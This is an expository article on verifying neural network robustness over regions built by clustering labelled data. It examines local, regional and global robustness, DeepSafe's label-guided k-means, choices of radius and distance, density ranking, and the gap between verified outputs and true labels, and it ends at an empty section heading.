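# Verifying Neural Network Robustness over Clusters of Data

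## What is the difference between local, regional and global robustness?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a given set. Ordinary testing is weaker because, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes, a test covers only one input. The property researchers most often try to prove is robustness, which means roughly that a small change to an input does not change the network's answer. Robustness matters most in applications such as aircraft collision avoidance and medical diagnosis, where a wrong answer can be fatal.

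Researchers usually sample test inputs and attempt one proof around each. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) tests this approach on the first hundred images of a test set. Le and Cao trained ten networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The networks differed only in their random seed, and all classified more than 99% of test images correctly. At one perturbation size, the verifier certified an average of 54.3% of the hundred images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks. Le and Cao then split the hundred images into halves. On MNIST, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other (a correlation above 0.96). On images of the surface of Mars, which the networks had to classify as frosty or frost-free, the correlation fell as low as 0.31.

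A hundred local robustness proofs cover only a hundred small neighbourhoods of the input space, and the score on the sample may poorly predict results on even the next fifty inputs. Covering more of the space requires a different property, but some properties that look suitable cannot hold.

### Classifiers and distances

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and computes a score for each possible label. Its answer, written F(x), is the label with the highest score. Layers of nodes connect the input to the scores. Each node computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies an activation function. The activation function in most of this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0.

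*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) works through a network small enough to follow by hand. The network has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden nodes that compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and one output that adds them. For the input (0.5, 0.5), the hidden values are 1 and 0, so the output is 1. The output is 2x₁ where x₁ exceeds x₂, and x₁ + x₂ elsewhere. All ReLU networks are made of linear pieces like these, which meet where the input to a hidden node crosses zero.

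An adversarial example is an input that the network misclassifies even though it is close to correctly classified inputs. In image recognition, the difference can be too slight for a person to notice. Three measures of closeness are common, and they give different values for two inputs that differ only by 0.3 in one coordinate and 0.4 in another. The L1 (Manhattan) distance is the sum of the differences, 0.7. The L2 (Euclidean) distance is the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.5. The L-infinity distance is the largest single difference, 0.4.

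The L1 distance between two points is never smaller than the L2 distance, which is never smaller than the L-infinity distance. A ball of radius r, meaning all the points within distance r of a centre, is therefore smallest under L1 and largest under L-infinity, so a radius is hard to interpret without knowing which distance it uses. The distances can differ widely for images. For example, shifting each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1, an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L1 distance of 78.4.

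### Local robustness

Fix one input x₀ and a distance ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

for every x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ F(x) = F(x₀).

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) also calls local robustness "pointwise robustness". The definition compares the network's outputs in a ball around an input x₀ with its own output F(x₀), not with the correct label. If F(x₀) is wrong, the network can be wrong throughout the ball and still pass, so verifiers normally start from inputs that the network classifies correctly.

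*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) identifies two drawbacks of local robustness. First, a result at one point may not hold at unchecked points. Second, someone has to choose the radius ε for each point. A large radius is reasonable deep inside a class, but only a tiny one may be reasonable near the border between two classes.

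An example in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows both drawbacks. The input is a single number, and there are five training points: 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 with label 1. A classifier trained with off-the-shelf software labels all five correctly and switches from 0 to 1 at about 0.6946. It is robust to a distance of about 0.3 at 1.0, but only to about 0.0054 at 0.7. All five points therefore pass a robustness check with ε = 0.005. Yet the classifier is not robust for any ε at the switching point itself, and no check of the five training points reveals this.

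### Why the obvious global property is always false

A natural repair is to drop the fixed input and quantify over all pairs:

for every x and x′: ‖x − x′‖ < ε ⇒ F(x) = F(x′).

In *DeepSafe*, the preprint that introduced verification over clusters, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) call this a "naive notion" of global robustness and reject it because it fails at legitimate boundaries between classes. Athavale and colleagues make the stronger claim that no non-trivial classifier can satisfy it.

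Suppose the network gives label A to a point a and a different label B to a point b, and the input domain is connected (all in one piece). Then a finite sequence of points in the domain leads from a to b, with each point less than ε from the next. The first point has label A and the last does not, so some two consecutive points have different labels. Those two points are less than ε apart, so the property is false.

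Even a perfect classifier fails global robustness, however small ε is, because an image that changes gradually from a 1 into a 7 has to change its label somewhere. In the five-point example, the label changes from 0 at 0.694 to 1 at 0.695.

Global robustness can hold for discrete inputs, but only trivially. Izza and Marques-Silva consider features with discrete values and measure distance by counting how many features have changed. A limit below one allows no changes, so every classifier is globally robust. Once the limit allows one feature to change, the property fails for every classifier that uses at least two labels.

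These results show that proofs of robustness at sampled points do not establish that the whole classifier is robust. But they do not support their stronger conclusion that any classifier declared locally robust "is guaranteed not to be so". A proof that the five-point classifier is robust at 1.0 with ε = 0.2 holds for that neighbourhood, whatever happens at 0.6946.

One can also weaken the global property to make it satisfiable, for instance by applying it only to inputs where the network is confident. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) instead lets the network decline to answer near a decision boundary. Several such modifications are in use, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed definition of global robustness.

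### Region robustness

The middle course is to choose a region R and a label ℓ in advance, and then to require

for every x in R: F(x) = ℓ.

The boundary objection doesn't apply to this property as long as the region stays on one side of the true boundary. In the five-point example, one might require label 0 from 0.0 to 0.4 and label 1 from 0.7 to 1.0. The classifier satisfies both requirements because it changes its label between 0.4 and 0.7, where neither applies. However, if it changes its label at the wrong place in that gap, no proof about the two regions will reveal the error.

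Mathematically, local robustness is a special case of regional robustness in which R is the ball around x₀ and ℓ is the label the network itself gives x₀. In practice, the two differ in where the region and the label come from. A region need not be centred on a data point. The label comes from outside the network, so a network that is consistently wrong across the region fails the check. Huang and colleagues partly anticipated this in 2016 by assuming a region around an image in which every point must have the same class, but that region still surrounded a single image, and the user had to supply it.

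The properties also differ in their quantifiers, which affects how much computation verification takes. Local and regional properties have one varying input, so a verifier analyzes a single run of the network. The global property has two inputs that vary together, so the verifier has to compare two runs. Athavale and colleagues call this a "2-safety property"; *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses "relational specification".

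Katz and colleagues found global robustness difficult to verify in practice. Their global property required nearby inputs to receive similar scores rather than identical labels, which avoided the boundary objection. But to check it, they had to give their solver two copies of the network, which doubled the number of variables and ReLUs. The wide input domain also made the check harder. In a small neighbourhood, many ReLUs stay on one side of zero and behave as linear functions, but fewer do over a large domain. In 2017 the solver could handle local robustness for networks of several hundred nodes and global robustness for networks of a few dozen. A regional check needs only one copy of the network, though a large region still makes verification harder because more ReLUs can switch inside it.

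### What a verifier returns

A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and usually searches the set for an input that violates the property. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. It may also run out of time before doing either.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest edition of an annual competition that compares verifiers on common problems. A typical problem is one digit image, one ε and one time limit. The previous year's rules, given in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), award 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and none for a timeout, and deduct 150 for a wrong verdict. When two tools disagree,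 the burden of proof is on the one that claims a violation, because the organisers can check its counterexample by running the network on it, whereas they have no such quick check for a claim that no violation exists.

Researchers therefore put weight on soundness. A verifier is sound if whatever it proves is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves or refutes the property. A verifier can be sound without being complete, as the two-input network of Athavale and colleagues illustrates. They enclose the network's possible outputs in a simple geometric shape and conclude that the output lies between 0 and 3, when it actually lies between 0 and 2. The estimate leaves out no possible output, so conclusions drawn from it are sound. But a tool that relied on it alone could never prove that the output stays below 2.5, although it does.

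Complete tools avoid this kind of failure, but their running time grows exponentially, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). The paper also reports that incomplete tools lose too much precision to succeed on deep networks.

Rounding also limits soundness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) states the verification problem for a theoretical network with real-number parameters, but computers round numbers. Le and Cao cite a benchmark that Manino and colleagues built to target rounding errors, on which 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong.

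Attack algorithms are an alternative that needs less computation. They search for an adversarial example near a given input, often by following the gradient of the network's scores. Finding one proves that the network is not robust near that input, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is robust, because the search may have missed an adversarial example. For this reason, Gopinath and colleagues criticize the use of attacks as evidence of robustness.

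Random testing can easily miss wrongly labelled inputs, as the five-point classifier shows. At the point 0.7 with ε = 0.00541, slightly more than the distance to the boundary, about 0.04% of the neighbourhood is wrongly labelled. A hundred random samples would miss all of these inputs about 96% of the time. Similarly, Leino and colleagues note that many heuristic defences of real networks against adversarial examples later proved ineffective against attacks adapted to them.

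### Where the regions come from

A verifier must be given a region to check, and one way to get regions is to group the labelled data with a clustering algorithm. *Modified K-means Algorithm with Local Optimality Guarantees* (Li, Metel and Takeda, 2025) describes the best-known one, k-means. K-means picks k data points as initial centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, then moves each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

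On the five training points, with k = 2 and initial centres 0.0 and 1.0, k-means puts 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one cluster and 0.7 and 1.0 in the other. The centres move to about 0.23 and 0.85, and the next pass changes nothing. The clusters happen to match the labels here, but k-means doesn't use labels and often puts points with different labels in the same cluster.

The algorithm also does not always find the best grouping. Its result depends heavily on the initial centres, and Li and colleagues show that it can stop even when moving a single point to another cluster would improve the grouping. In their example, the points are −4, −2, 0, 1.5 and 2.5, and the initial centres are 0 and 2.5. The algorithm stops with 0 in the left-hand cluster and a total squared distance of 8.5. Moving 0 to the right-hand cluster would reduce the total to about 5.2.

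The idea of using clusters for verification dates from the autumn of 2017. Verification techniques of the time could prove that a network behaved consistently throughout a region, but they did not help users choose which regions to check. In September, Katz and colleagues listed the automatic choice of points or domains as future work and suggested that the distribution of the training data could guide it. In October, two of them, Guy Katz and Clark Barrett, released the DeepSafe preprint with Divya Gopinath and Corina Păsăreanu, and the conference version followed a year later (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2018). *DeepSafe* chooses regions by applying k-means repeatedly until each cluster holds training points of only one label, then passes the resulting regions to Reluplex, an existing verifier.

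## How are labelled data grouped into regions worth checking?

Label-guided k-means, which Gopinath and colleagues devised for DeepSafe, uses the labels to determine which clusters to split again and into how many parts.

The algorithm takes in all the labelled data from the training, validation and test sets. If no labelled data exist, Gopinath and colleagues suggest generating random inputs and labelling them with a trained network. A person must then check the labels, because otherwise the network would be judged against its own answers. The clustering usually does not use the network, so the same regions can be used to check any number of networks built for the same task.

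### Splitting until every cluster is pure

The algorithm begins by setting k to the number of different labels in the data and running k-means. It leaves alone any pure cluster, meaning one whose points all share a label. A mixed cluster goes through k-means again on its own, with k now equal to the number of labels in that cluster. For handwritten digits, k starts at 10, but a cluster that mixes only 4s and 9s is split with k = 2. In pseudocode:

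```
LabelGuidedKMeans(data):
    waiting ← [data]
    pure ← []
    while waiting is not empty:
        S ← take one cluster from waiting
        k ← number of different labels in S
        if k = 1:
            add S to pure
        else:
            split S into k clusters with k-means
            add the non-empty ones to waiting
    return pure
```

A small example of the procedure uses fifteen points in the plane, in three groups of five. The first group is five stars, at the corners of the unit square and at its centre, (0.5, 0.5). Five circles lie in the same layout around (4.5, 0.5), and five more stars around (10.5, 0.5).

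There are two labels, so k = 2. The initial centres are (0, 0) and (11, 1), and distance is Euclidean. The point closest to the boundary between the two clusters is the circle at (5, 1), whose squared distance is 26 from the left-hand centre and 36 from the right-hand one, so it joins the left-hand cluster, as do all the other circles. The centres move to (2.5, 0.5) and (10.5, 0.5), and the next pass changes nothing. The right-hand cluster holds only five stars, so it is pure. The left-hand cluster holds five stars and five circles, so k-means runs again on those ten points, starting from (0, 0) and (5, 1), and separates the stars from the circles. The algorithm ends with three pure clusters for two labels, without anyone choosing the number of clusters in advance.

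As with ordinary k-means, the outcome depends on the initial centres, so the same data can produce different regions for a verifier to check. If the second run starts from (0, 0) and (0, 1) instead, k-means converges to a lower and an upper row of the ten points, each containing both stars and circles. The algorithm then needs another round to separate the labels within each row, and it can end with five clusters instead of the earlier three.

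The MATLAB code that Gopinath and colleagues print appears to differ from their description in one respect. The code is for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose networks have five inputs. It passes k-means a table with six columns, the last of which is the label, so a difference in label adds to the distance between two points. This would tend to separate points with different labels and produce pure clusters sooner. The size of the effect would depend on the scale of the five inputs.

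Because purity is the only stopping condition, splitting can continue until a cluster contains one point. A lone star among circles ends up in its own cluster, and if stars and circles alternate along a line, every point does. If two identical inputs have different labels, k-means cannot separate them by distance, so the loop never ends unless someone removes one of them.

Gopinath and colleagues give two possible explanations for a large number of single-point clusters. If the clusters are in a sparse part of the input space, there may be too few training data, which would be a reason to collect more and retrain. If they are in a dense part, noise or redundant attributes may be forcing repeated splits. Gopinath and colleagues suggest clustering such data at a higher layer of abstraction, using fewer and more relevant attributes. The clustering software can also add single-point clusters.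 Octave, a free program similar to MATLAB, by default refills a cluster that has lost all its points with a single point.

A cluster with only one point has a region of radius zero, so running the network once on that input checks the whole region and no verifier is needed.

### From a cluster to a ball

Gopinath and colleagues turn each pure cluster into a ball around its centroid c, the mean of the cluster's points. For a cluster of n points x₁, …, xₙ, they consider two radii:

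R = the largest of the distances ‖xᵢ − c‖

r = (‖x₁ − c‖ + … + ‖xₙ − c‖) / n

The ball of radius R contains the whole cluster, but Gopinath and colleagues check only the ball of radius r. They argue that the edge of a cluster may have few data points nearby, so the correct label could change there, while inputs deep inside are more likely to share the cluster's label. The next section examines that assumption.

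Averaging handles outliers well. Suppose nine points with the same label lie at 0 on a line and a tenth lies at 1. The centroid is 0.1 and R is 0.9, so the ball of radius R reaches from −0.8 to 1.0. A ball with the average radius, 0.18, contains the nine points and excludes the tenth.

Shrinking the balls can also remove contradictions between clusters. K-means assigns each point to one cluster, but the balls drawn around the clusters can overlap. Suppose the circles in the three-group example were centred on (2.3, 0.5) instead of (4.5, 0.5). In L1 distance, the corners of each group are 1 away from its centre, so R = 1 for both groups. The point (1.4, 0.5) is 0.9 from both centres, so it would have to be classified as both a star and a circle, which no network could do. With r = 0.8, the two balls don't touch. If the centres were only 1.5 apart, however, the smaller balls would overlap too.

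In the original example the clusters are far apart, and shrinking has a less welcome effect. Each cluster has four points at L1 distance 1 from its centroid and one at distance 0. So R = 1 and

r = (4 × 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.8.

Of the five points, only the centre one lies inside the region to be checked, even though the four corner points were most of the evidence for drawing a region there.

A proof over the shrunken region is no substitute for testing the network on the labelled data. Suppose a network wrongly outputs "circle" near the first group wherever x + y exceeds 1.9. Since x + y never exceeds 1.8 in the ball of radius 0.8, a verifier can prove that the network outputs "star" throughout the ball. Yet the network misclassifies the star at (1, 1), which belongs to the cluster but lies outside the ball. Running the network on the five stars would reveal the error.

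The ball also covers space outside the range of the data. An L1 ball in the plane is a diamond, and this one reaches from −0.3 to 1.3 on each axis. Its area is 1.28, of which 0.36, or 28%, lies outside the square with the stars at its corners. The mismatch grows with dimension. With points at all 32 corners of a five-dimensional unit cube and one at its centre, R is 2.5 and r is about 2.42. The smaller ball excludes 32 of the 33 points, but its volume is about 22 times that of the cube, so nearly all of it lies outside the range of the data.

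These layouts were chosen to be unfavourable. The share of a cluster's points that fall outside r depends on how the distances are distributed, and it was only a tenth in the outlier example. Anyone reporting a verified cluster could give this share alongside r, since it only requires counting the points outside r.

In their practical guidance, *Neural network verification for safety-critical applications*, Grese and Pasareanu set the radius differently. They also start from label-guided k-means, but then use a verifier to find the verified radius, which is how far one can move from the centroid before the network's answer changes. This radius can be larger than R, so the ball may include the corners. If the network switches from star to circle at x = 2.5, the verified radius around (0.5, 0.5) is 2, and the ball contains all five stars.

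The drawback is that the network now determines the size of the region it is tested on. Suppose the network switches too early, at x = 0.9, and puts two of the stars on the wrong side. A check at r = 0.8 would fail and return a wrongly labelled point such as (1.2, 0.5). The search for a verified radius would stop at 0.4 and report a smaller safe region. A user would suspect an error only if they noticed that 0.4 is well below the cluster's own radius. Grese and Pasareanu expect their regions to be larger than those from checks around individual inputs, because each region comes from several points with the same label. They offer this as an intuition and give no measurements in the guidance.

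### Manhattan or Euclidean distance?

These radii depend on the choice of distance. Under L2, the corner stars are 0.71 from their centroid instead of 1, and r is 0.57 instead of 0.8. Gopinath and colleagues use L2 to cluster the five-dimensional aircraft data and L1 for MNIST images, which have 784 dimensions. They reason that L2 becomes a poorer guide to similarity as dimensions increase.

Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim made the classic case for this view in 2001, in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*. They measured relative contrast, the gap between the farthest and nearest points divided by the distance to the nearest. When contrast is close to zero, all points are about equally far away and "nearest" means little. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew ten random points and compared the contrast under the two distances. L1 gave the higher contrast in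 85% of trials in two dimensions and 98.2% in 100 dimensions.

That result held up in a larger version of the experiment. *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse* (Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban, 2020) used 100 points and found L1 ahead in almost every trial from two dimensions upwards.

The size of the advantage is another matter. Aggarwal and colleagues also derived how contrast behaves for two uniformly random points in d dimensions. For the distance Lp, which sums the p-th powers of the coordinate differences and takes the p-th root, the expected contrast approaches

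C × √(1/(2p + 1)) / √d,

where C is a constant. Changing from L2 to L1 multiplies this by √(5/3), or about 1.29. Going from 5 dimensions to 784 divides it by about 12.5. The better distance recovers only a small part of what the extra dimensions take away.

Higher contrast also does not necessarily make nearby points more likely to share a label, which label-guided clustering needs. Mirkes and colleagues tested something close to this on 37 two-class problems from 25 databases, predicting each point's label from its eleven nearest neighbours. They found no statistically significant difference between L1, L2 and L0.5. All but two of their databases had fewer than 200 attributes, so the evidence for data as high-dimensional as MNIST is limited. Still, the results give little reason to expect better clusters from L1 because of contrast alone.

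More recent theory supports this. *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) proves that for broad classes of distributions the length of a random vector concentrates around a typical value, whatever p is. The probability of a given relative deviation from that value falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. The paper also identifies distributions for which changing the distance by choosing a sufficiently small p does help. However, its theorems assume independent coordinates with the same distribution, and neighbouring pixels in an image of a digit are far from independent.

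The choice of distance can also move the centre of the region. *Statistics Toolbox*, an older MATLAB manual, specifies that with L1 each centroid is the component-wise median of the cluster, and Octave's documentation calls this algorithm k-medians. Gopinath and colleagues describe their centroids as means, but if they used MATLAB's built-in L1 option for MNIST, the centres were medians. The mean and median coincide in the three-group example, but they can differ a good deal for images. If a pixel is black (0) in 60 images of a cluster and white (1) in the other 40, its mean is 0.4 and its median is 0. The mean image is a grey blur with softer edges than the median image, and balls around the two images are different regions.

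Concentration also affects what shrinking the radius from R to r achieves. If images have 784 pixels with independent, uniformly random values between 0 and 1, their L1 distances from the grey image whose pixels are all 0.5 average 196, with a standard deviation of only about 4. Nearly all the images therefore lie in a thin shell around that centre. Setting the radius to the average excludes about half of them and leaves most of the rest just inside the ball's surface. The effect should be weaker for real digits, which have far more structure than random noise. Still, clusters of images may not resemble the solid balls of data, thinning out towards the edge, that we picture in two or three dimensions.

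### Ranking clusters by density

Gopinath and colleagues verify only the densest clusters. They define a cluster's density as n/r, where n is the number of points and r is their average distance from the centroid. In a dense cluster, many points with the same label lie close together, so a different label among them would be surprising. When a cluster is sparse, a few scattered points are the only evidence for the label of a large region. If the verifier found a violation there, it would be hard to tell whether the network or the cluster was wrong.

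The price is that sparse parts of the input space go unchecked, including places where the network had few training examples to learn from.

Density is also the only safeguard against pure clusters with large gaps in them. If the last two groups in the three-group example swap labels, the middle group becomes stars and the right-hand group becomes circles. The first run of k-means produces the same two clusters as before, but both are now pure, so the algorithm stops. The left-hand cluster has ten stars in two separate groups, and its centroid, (2.5, 0.5), falls in the empty space between them. In L1 distance, R = 3 and r = 2.4.

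Ideally, the density would fall sharply, but it drops by only a third, from 5/0.8 = 6.25 in each original cluster to 10/2.4 = 4.17 in the new one. The area of the ball grows from 1.28 to 11.52, so dividing the number of points by area instead of radius gives a drop of 78%, from 3.9 to 0.87.

The reason is that n/r measures density as if space had one dimension, whereas the volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as r to the power d. When r doubles, a cluster needs only twice as many points to keep the same n/r, but to stay as dense it needs four times as many in the plane and 32 times as many in five dimensions. The ranking therefore favours large clusters. For example, a cluster with 30 points and r = 2 has an n/r of 15 and ranks above one with 10 points and r = 1, whose n/r is 10, although in five dimensions the smaller cluster is almost eleven times as dense.

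Dividing by volume would solve this in low dimensions, but for images with 784 dimensions, a 1% increase in radius multiplies the volume by about 2,400, so the number of points would hardly affect the ranking. One could replace d with the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary, but estimates of that number disagree widely. Mirkes and colleagues applied five methods to one database with 5,000 attributes and obtained values from about 2 to 1,465.

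The density n/r is a workable rough guide to which clusters to check first, provided the clusters come from the same dataset and are measured with the same distance. The same five stars have a density of 6.25 under L1 and 8.84 under L2, and rescaling the inputs would change both figures. A cluster with a high density may still not fill its ball, and plotting or listing the distances from the centroid would give a better idea of whether it does.

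## Why should every input in a cluster have the same correct label?

A verifier needs a label to check each ball against, but only the labelled points come with one. DeepSafe gives the whole ball the label of its cluster. Gopinath and colleagues state the assumption behind this step as Hypothesis 1. For a cluster with centroid c, average radius r and label ℓ,

for every x: ‖x − c‖ ≤ r ⇒ label(x) = ℓ,

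where label(x) is the true label of x. The network does not appear in the formula. The assumption concerns the task, and it would be true or false even if nobody had trained a network.

### The argument from nearby points

The assumption rests on the idea that inputs close together usually share a label. A dense cluster consists of nearby points with the same label, so the inputs between them should have that label too. Gopinath and colleagues claim only that clustering is accurate in close neighbourhoods of known inputs, not that it could replace the network as a classifier.

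In most tasks, nearby inputs usually share a label, but this fails where a class boundary passes between them. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that in image classification, a small change to a few attributes can change the label of some inputs. The argument therefore has to assume that the ball contains no class boundary, which is almost the conclusion it is meant to support.

Density is weaker evidence for this assumption than it looks. n/r can stay fairly high even when the centroid lies in an empty gap between two groups, as the ten-star cluster in the previous section showed. Gopinath and colleagues also justify trusting dense clusters by saying that it "seems undesirable" for a network to assign a different label within the average distance. But that is undesirable only if the true label is the same there, which is what the argument is supposed to justify.

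The least secure step is from the cluster's members to the inputs between them, because a class need not contain the points between its members. For example, the average of two handwritten 1s that slant in opposite directions is a faint X. The problem can also occur at the centroid itself. Four stars at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have their centroid at (0, 0), and each is at distance 1 from it, so r equals R and the ball does not shrink. If the inputs within 0.2 of the centre are really circles, and the data happen to include none of them, the assumption fails at the centroid. Gopinath and colleagues shrink their balls because they distrust the edges, but in this example the wrong labels are in the middle. Because distances concentrate in high dimensions, hollow clusters like this may be common there.

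### What the verifier proves

A training point has a recorded label, which a person or a program assigned. A new point has a true label, which a competent judge would give it. The network also outputs a label for each point. A verifier receives the network, the ball and ℓ, so it can prove things only about the network's outputs.

The DeepSafe preprint conflates the network's prediction, F(x), with the correct label, label(x), between equations 3 and 4. In equation 2, the solver searches the ball for a point x where some wrong label ℓ′ scores at least as high as ℓ. If no such point exists for any ℓ′, then ℓ has the top score throughout the ball, so F(x) = ℓ (equation 3). Gopinath and colleagues then write that Hypothesis 1 follows, and equation 4 states that label(x) = ℓ for every x in the ball.

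Equation 4 does not follow from equation 3. A network that outputs "star" for every possible input satisfies equation 3 for every star cluster, even one whose ball is half full of circles. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a classifier that always answers "dogs", which is perfectly robust but unreliable. Equation 4 would hold if label(x) meant the network's output, but then it would no longer be Hypothesis 1.

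The abstract of the published version still describes inputs in safe regions as "guaranteed to be classified correctly". The proof shows only that the network classifies every point in the ball correctly if Hypothesis 1 is true of the ball.

The same gap runs through the wider literature on adversarial examples. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three definitions in common use. For an original input x and a perturbed input x′, they are:

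- F(x′) ≠ F(x): the prediction changes.
- F(x′) ≠ label(x): the prediction differs from the original input's true label.
- F(x′) ≠ label(x′): the prediction differs from the perturbed input's own true label.

Only the last of these describes an actual mistake at x′, and researchers usually can't measure it because nobody has labelled x′. DeepSafe measures disagreement with a label taken from other points. If Hypothesis 1 holds, that disagreement is a mistake. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) gives a comparable condition for single images, under which a changed prediction is a mistake if the two images look similar to a human judge and the network was right about the original.

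### When the cluster's label is wrong

A check can turn out in four ways, depending on whether the network agrees with the cluster's label and whether that label is true.

| | Network gives the cluster's label | Network gives another label |
|---|---|---|
| **Cluster's label is true** | Justified safe region | Real error |
| **Cluster's label is false** | Wrongly certified region | False alarm |

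In the left-hand column, the verifier has proved agreement throughout the ball, and the label counts as true only if it is true at every point. In the right-hand column, the verifier has returned one counterexample, and only that point's true label matters.

Gopinath and colleagues discuss both kinds of failure shown in the bottom row. They call false alarms "invalid adversarial examples" and attribute them to noise from irrelevant attributes, which a network learns to ignore but which still affect the distance between inputs. They call wrongly certified regions "invalid safety regions", where the network assigns the cluster's label but that label is wrong for some inputs. They expect these regions when the training data are not representative enough.

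A false alarm is much easier to catch than a wrongly certified region. Gopinath and colleagues rely on a user or domain expert to judge whether each counterexample is valid, as they did with the developers of the aircraft system. When the verifier wrongly certifies a region, it returns no point for the expert to examine. The two mistakes behind a wrong certification, one in the network's output and one in the cluster's label, also tend to occur together. If the data contain no circles in some area, a network trained on them will probably output "star" there, and a cluster built from them will also be labeled "star".

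In the earlier example of four stars with unsampled circles at their centre, a perfectly accurate network outputs "circle" at (0, 0) and fails the check, while a network that outputs "star" everywhere passes. Retraining the accurate network until it passed would make it wrong at (0, 0). More generally, if a ball contains any point whose true label is not ℓ, every network that passes is wrong at that point.

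*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) distinguishes the corresponding errors for single images. An adversarial example is "perturbation-based" if modifying the image changes the prediction but not the true label, and "invariance-based" if it changes the true label but not the prediction. In the paper's experiments, classifiers trained to resist perturbation-based examples were more vulnerable to invariance-based ones than classifiers without such training.

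The table is a simplification. With more than two labels, the network can be wrong even when the alarm is false. If an image is truly a 4, the cluster's label is 9 and the network outputs 7, both the label and the output are wrong. Dismissing a false alarm also does not show that the rest of the ball is safe, because the verifier stopped at the first violation it found. Some inputs have no true label. For example, a ball around images of digits may contain smudges that nobody could read. Hypothesis 1 is false of these too, though it is unclear what the network should output.

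### Noise, gaps and irrelevant features

Random labelling errors mostly break up good regions. If an annotator mislabels 1% of points at random, a group of 100 points that truly share a label has only a 37% chance of all having the same label in the data, so label-guided k-means will usually split it. The mislabelled points tend to end up alone, in clusters of radius zero. Systematic errors are worse for the assumption. If an annotator reads every 1 with a long upstroke as a 7, those images can form a dense, pure cluster with the wrong label.

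A less strict stopping rule would tolerate random noise. Granular-ball computing, a family of classification methods, builds regions in nearly the same way as DeepSafe, but it stops splitting a ball once the majority label's share reaches a threshold, which can be below 100% (Xia, Dai and colleagues, *An Efficient and Adaptive Granular-ball Generation Method in Classification Problem*, 2022). This is reasonable for a classifier, but under the same rule DeepSafe would check balls that contain known exceptions to Hypothesis 1, unless someone confirmed that the exceptions were labelling mistakes.

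Even if every sampled point is labeled correctly, the sample can miss small regions where the correct label is different. If a pocket of circles makes up one in a million inputs, a random sample of 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set, will miss it entirely 94% of the time. If the pocket makes up one in 60,000 inputs, the sample will still miss it 37% of the time. Nothing in the sample then prevents the clustering algorithm from drawing a ball that overlaps the pocket.

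Irrelevant features can enlarge a ball until it crosses a boundary that would be clear from the data without them. Suppose the label depends only on x, which runs from 0 to 1 and separates stars from circles at 0.5, while y is irrelevant and runs from 0 to 200. Four stars lie at x = 0 with y = 0, 10, 20 and 30, and all the sampled circles have y above 100. The stars form a pure cluster with its centroid at (0, 15) and r = 10. This radius comes entirely from differences in y, but it also extends the ball far enough in x to contain (1, 15), which is a circle. An accurate network would ignore y and output "circle" at that point, so the check would produce a false alarm.

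Rescaling the inputs or leaving out y would help, provided that someone knows which attributes matter.

### Overlapping clusters with different labels

The balls around two clusters can overlap, as the previous section showed. *Algebraic, Topological, and Mereological Foundations of Existential Granules* (2023) notes that splitting a granular ball into smaller ones does not partition it.

A ball can even contain labelled points from another cluster. For example, a dataset could have stars at (0, 5), (0, 0) and (0, −5), and circles at (2.5, 0.5) and (2.5, −0.5). Starting from (0, 0) and (2.5, 0.5), k-means with Euclidean distance stops with two pure clusters, one of stars and one of circles. The star cluster has its centroid at (0, 0) and an average radius of 3.33, so its ball contains both circles, which are only 2.55 from the centroid. The ball around the circles has a radius of 0.5 and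 lies entirely inside the ball around the stars.

The data used to build the star cluster are therefore enough to show that Hypothesis 1 is false for it. No network can pass both checks, because at a shared point one requires "star" to score higher than "circle" and the other requires the reverse. Equation 3 in the preprint uses "at least as high", so a network with tied scores throughout the overlap would satisfy it for both clusters. But the query in equation 2 counts a tie as a violation, so the verifier would reject that network on both clusters.

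Gopinath and colleagues suggest that the smaller radius can exclude such overlaps, but it doesn't in this example. The density ranking offers some protection, since the star cluster's n/r is only 0.9. But having ten nearly identical stars at each of the three positions would raise the cluster's density to 9 and leave the ball almost unchanged.

To remove overlaps, Xia and colleagues add a step to granular-ball generation that further splits any ball that overlaps one with a different label. DeepSafe could borrow this step, or at least report these overlaps before starting the verifier. Two balls overlap exactly when the distance between their centres is no more than the sum of their radii. Measuring the distance from every labelled point to every centroid would also reveal any contradicting labels inside a ball.

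### How far apart are the classes?

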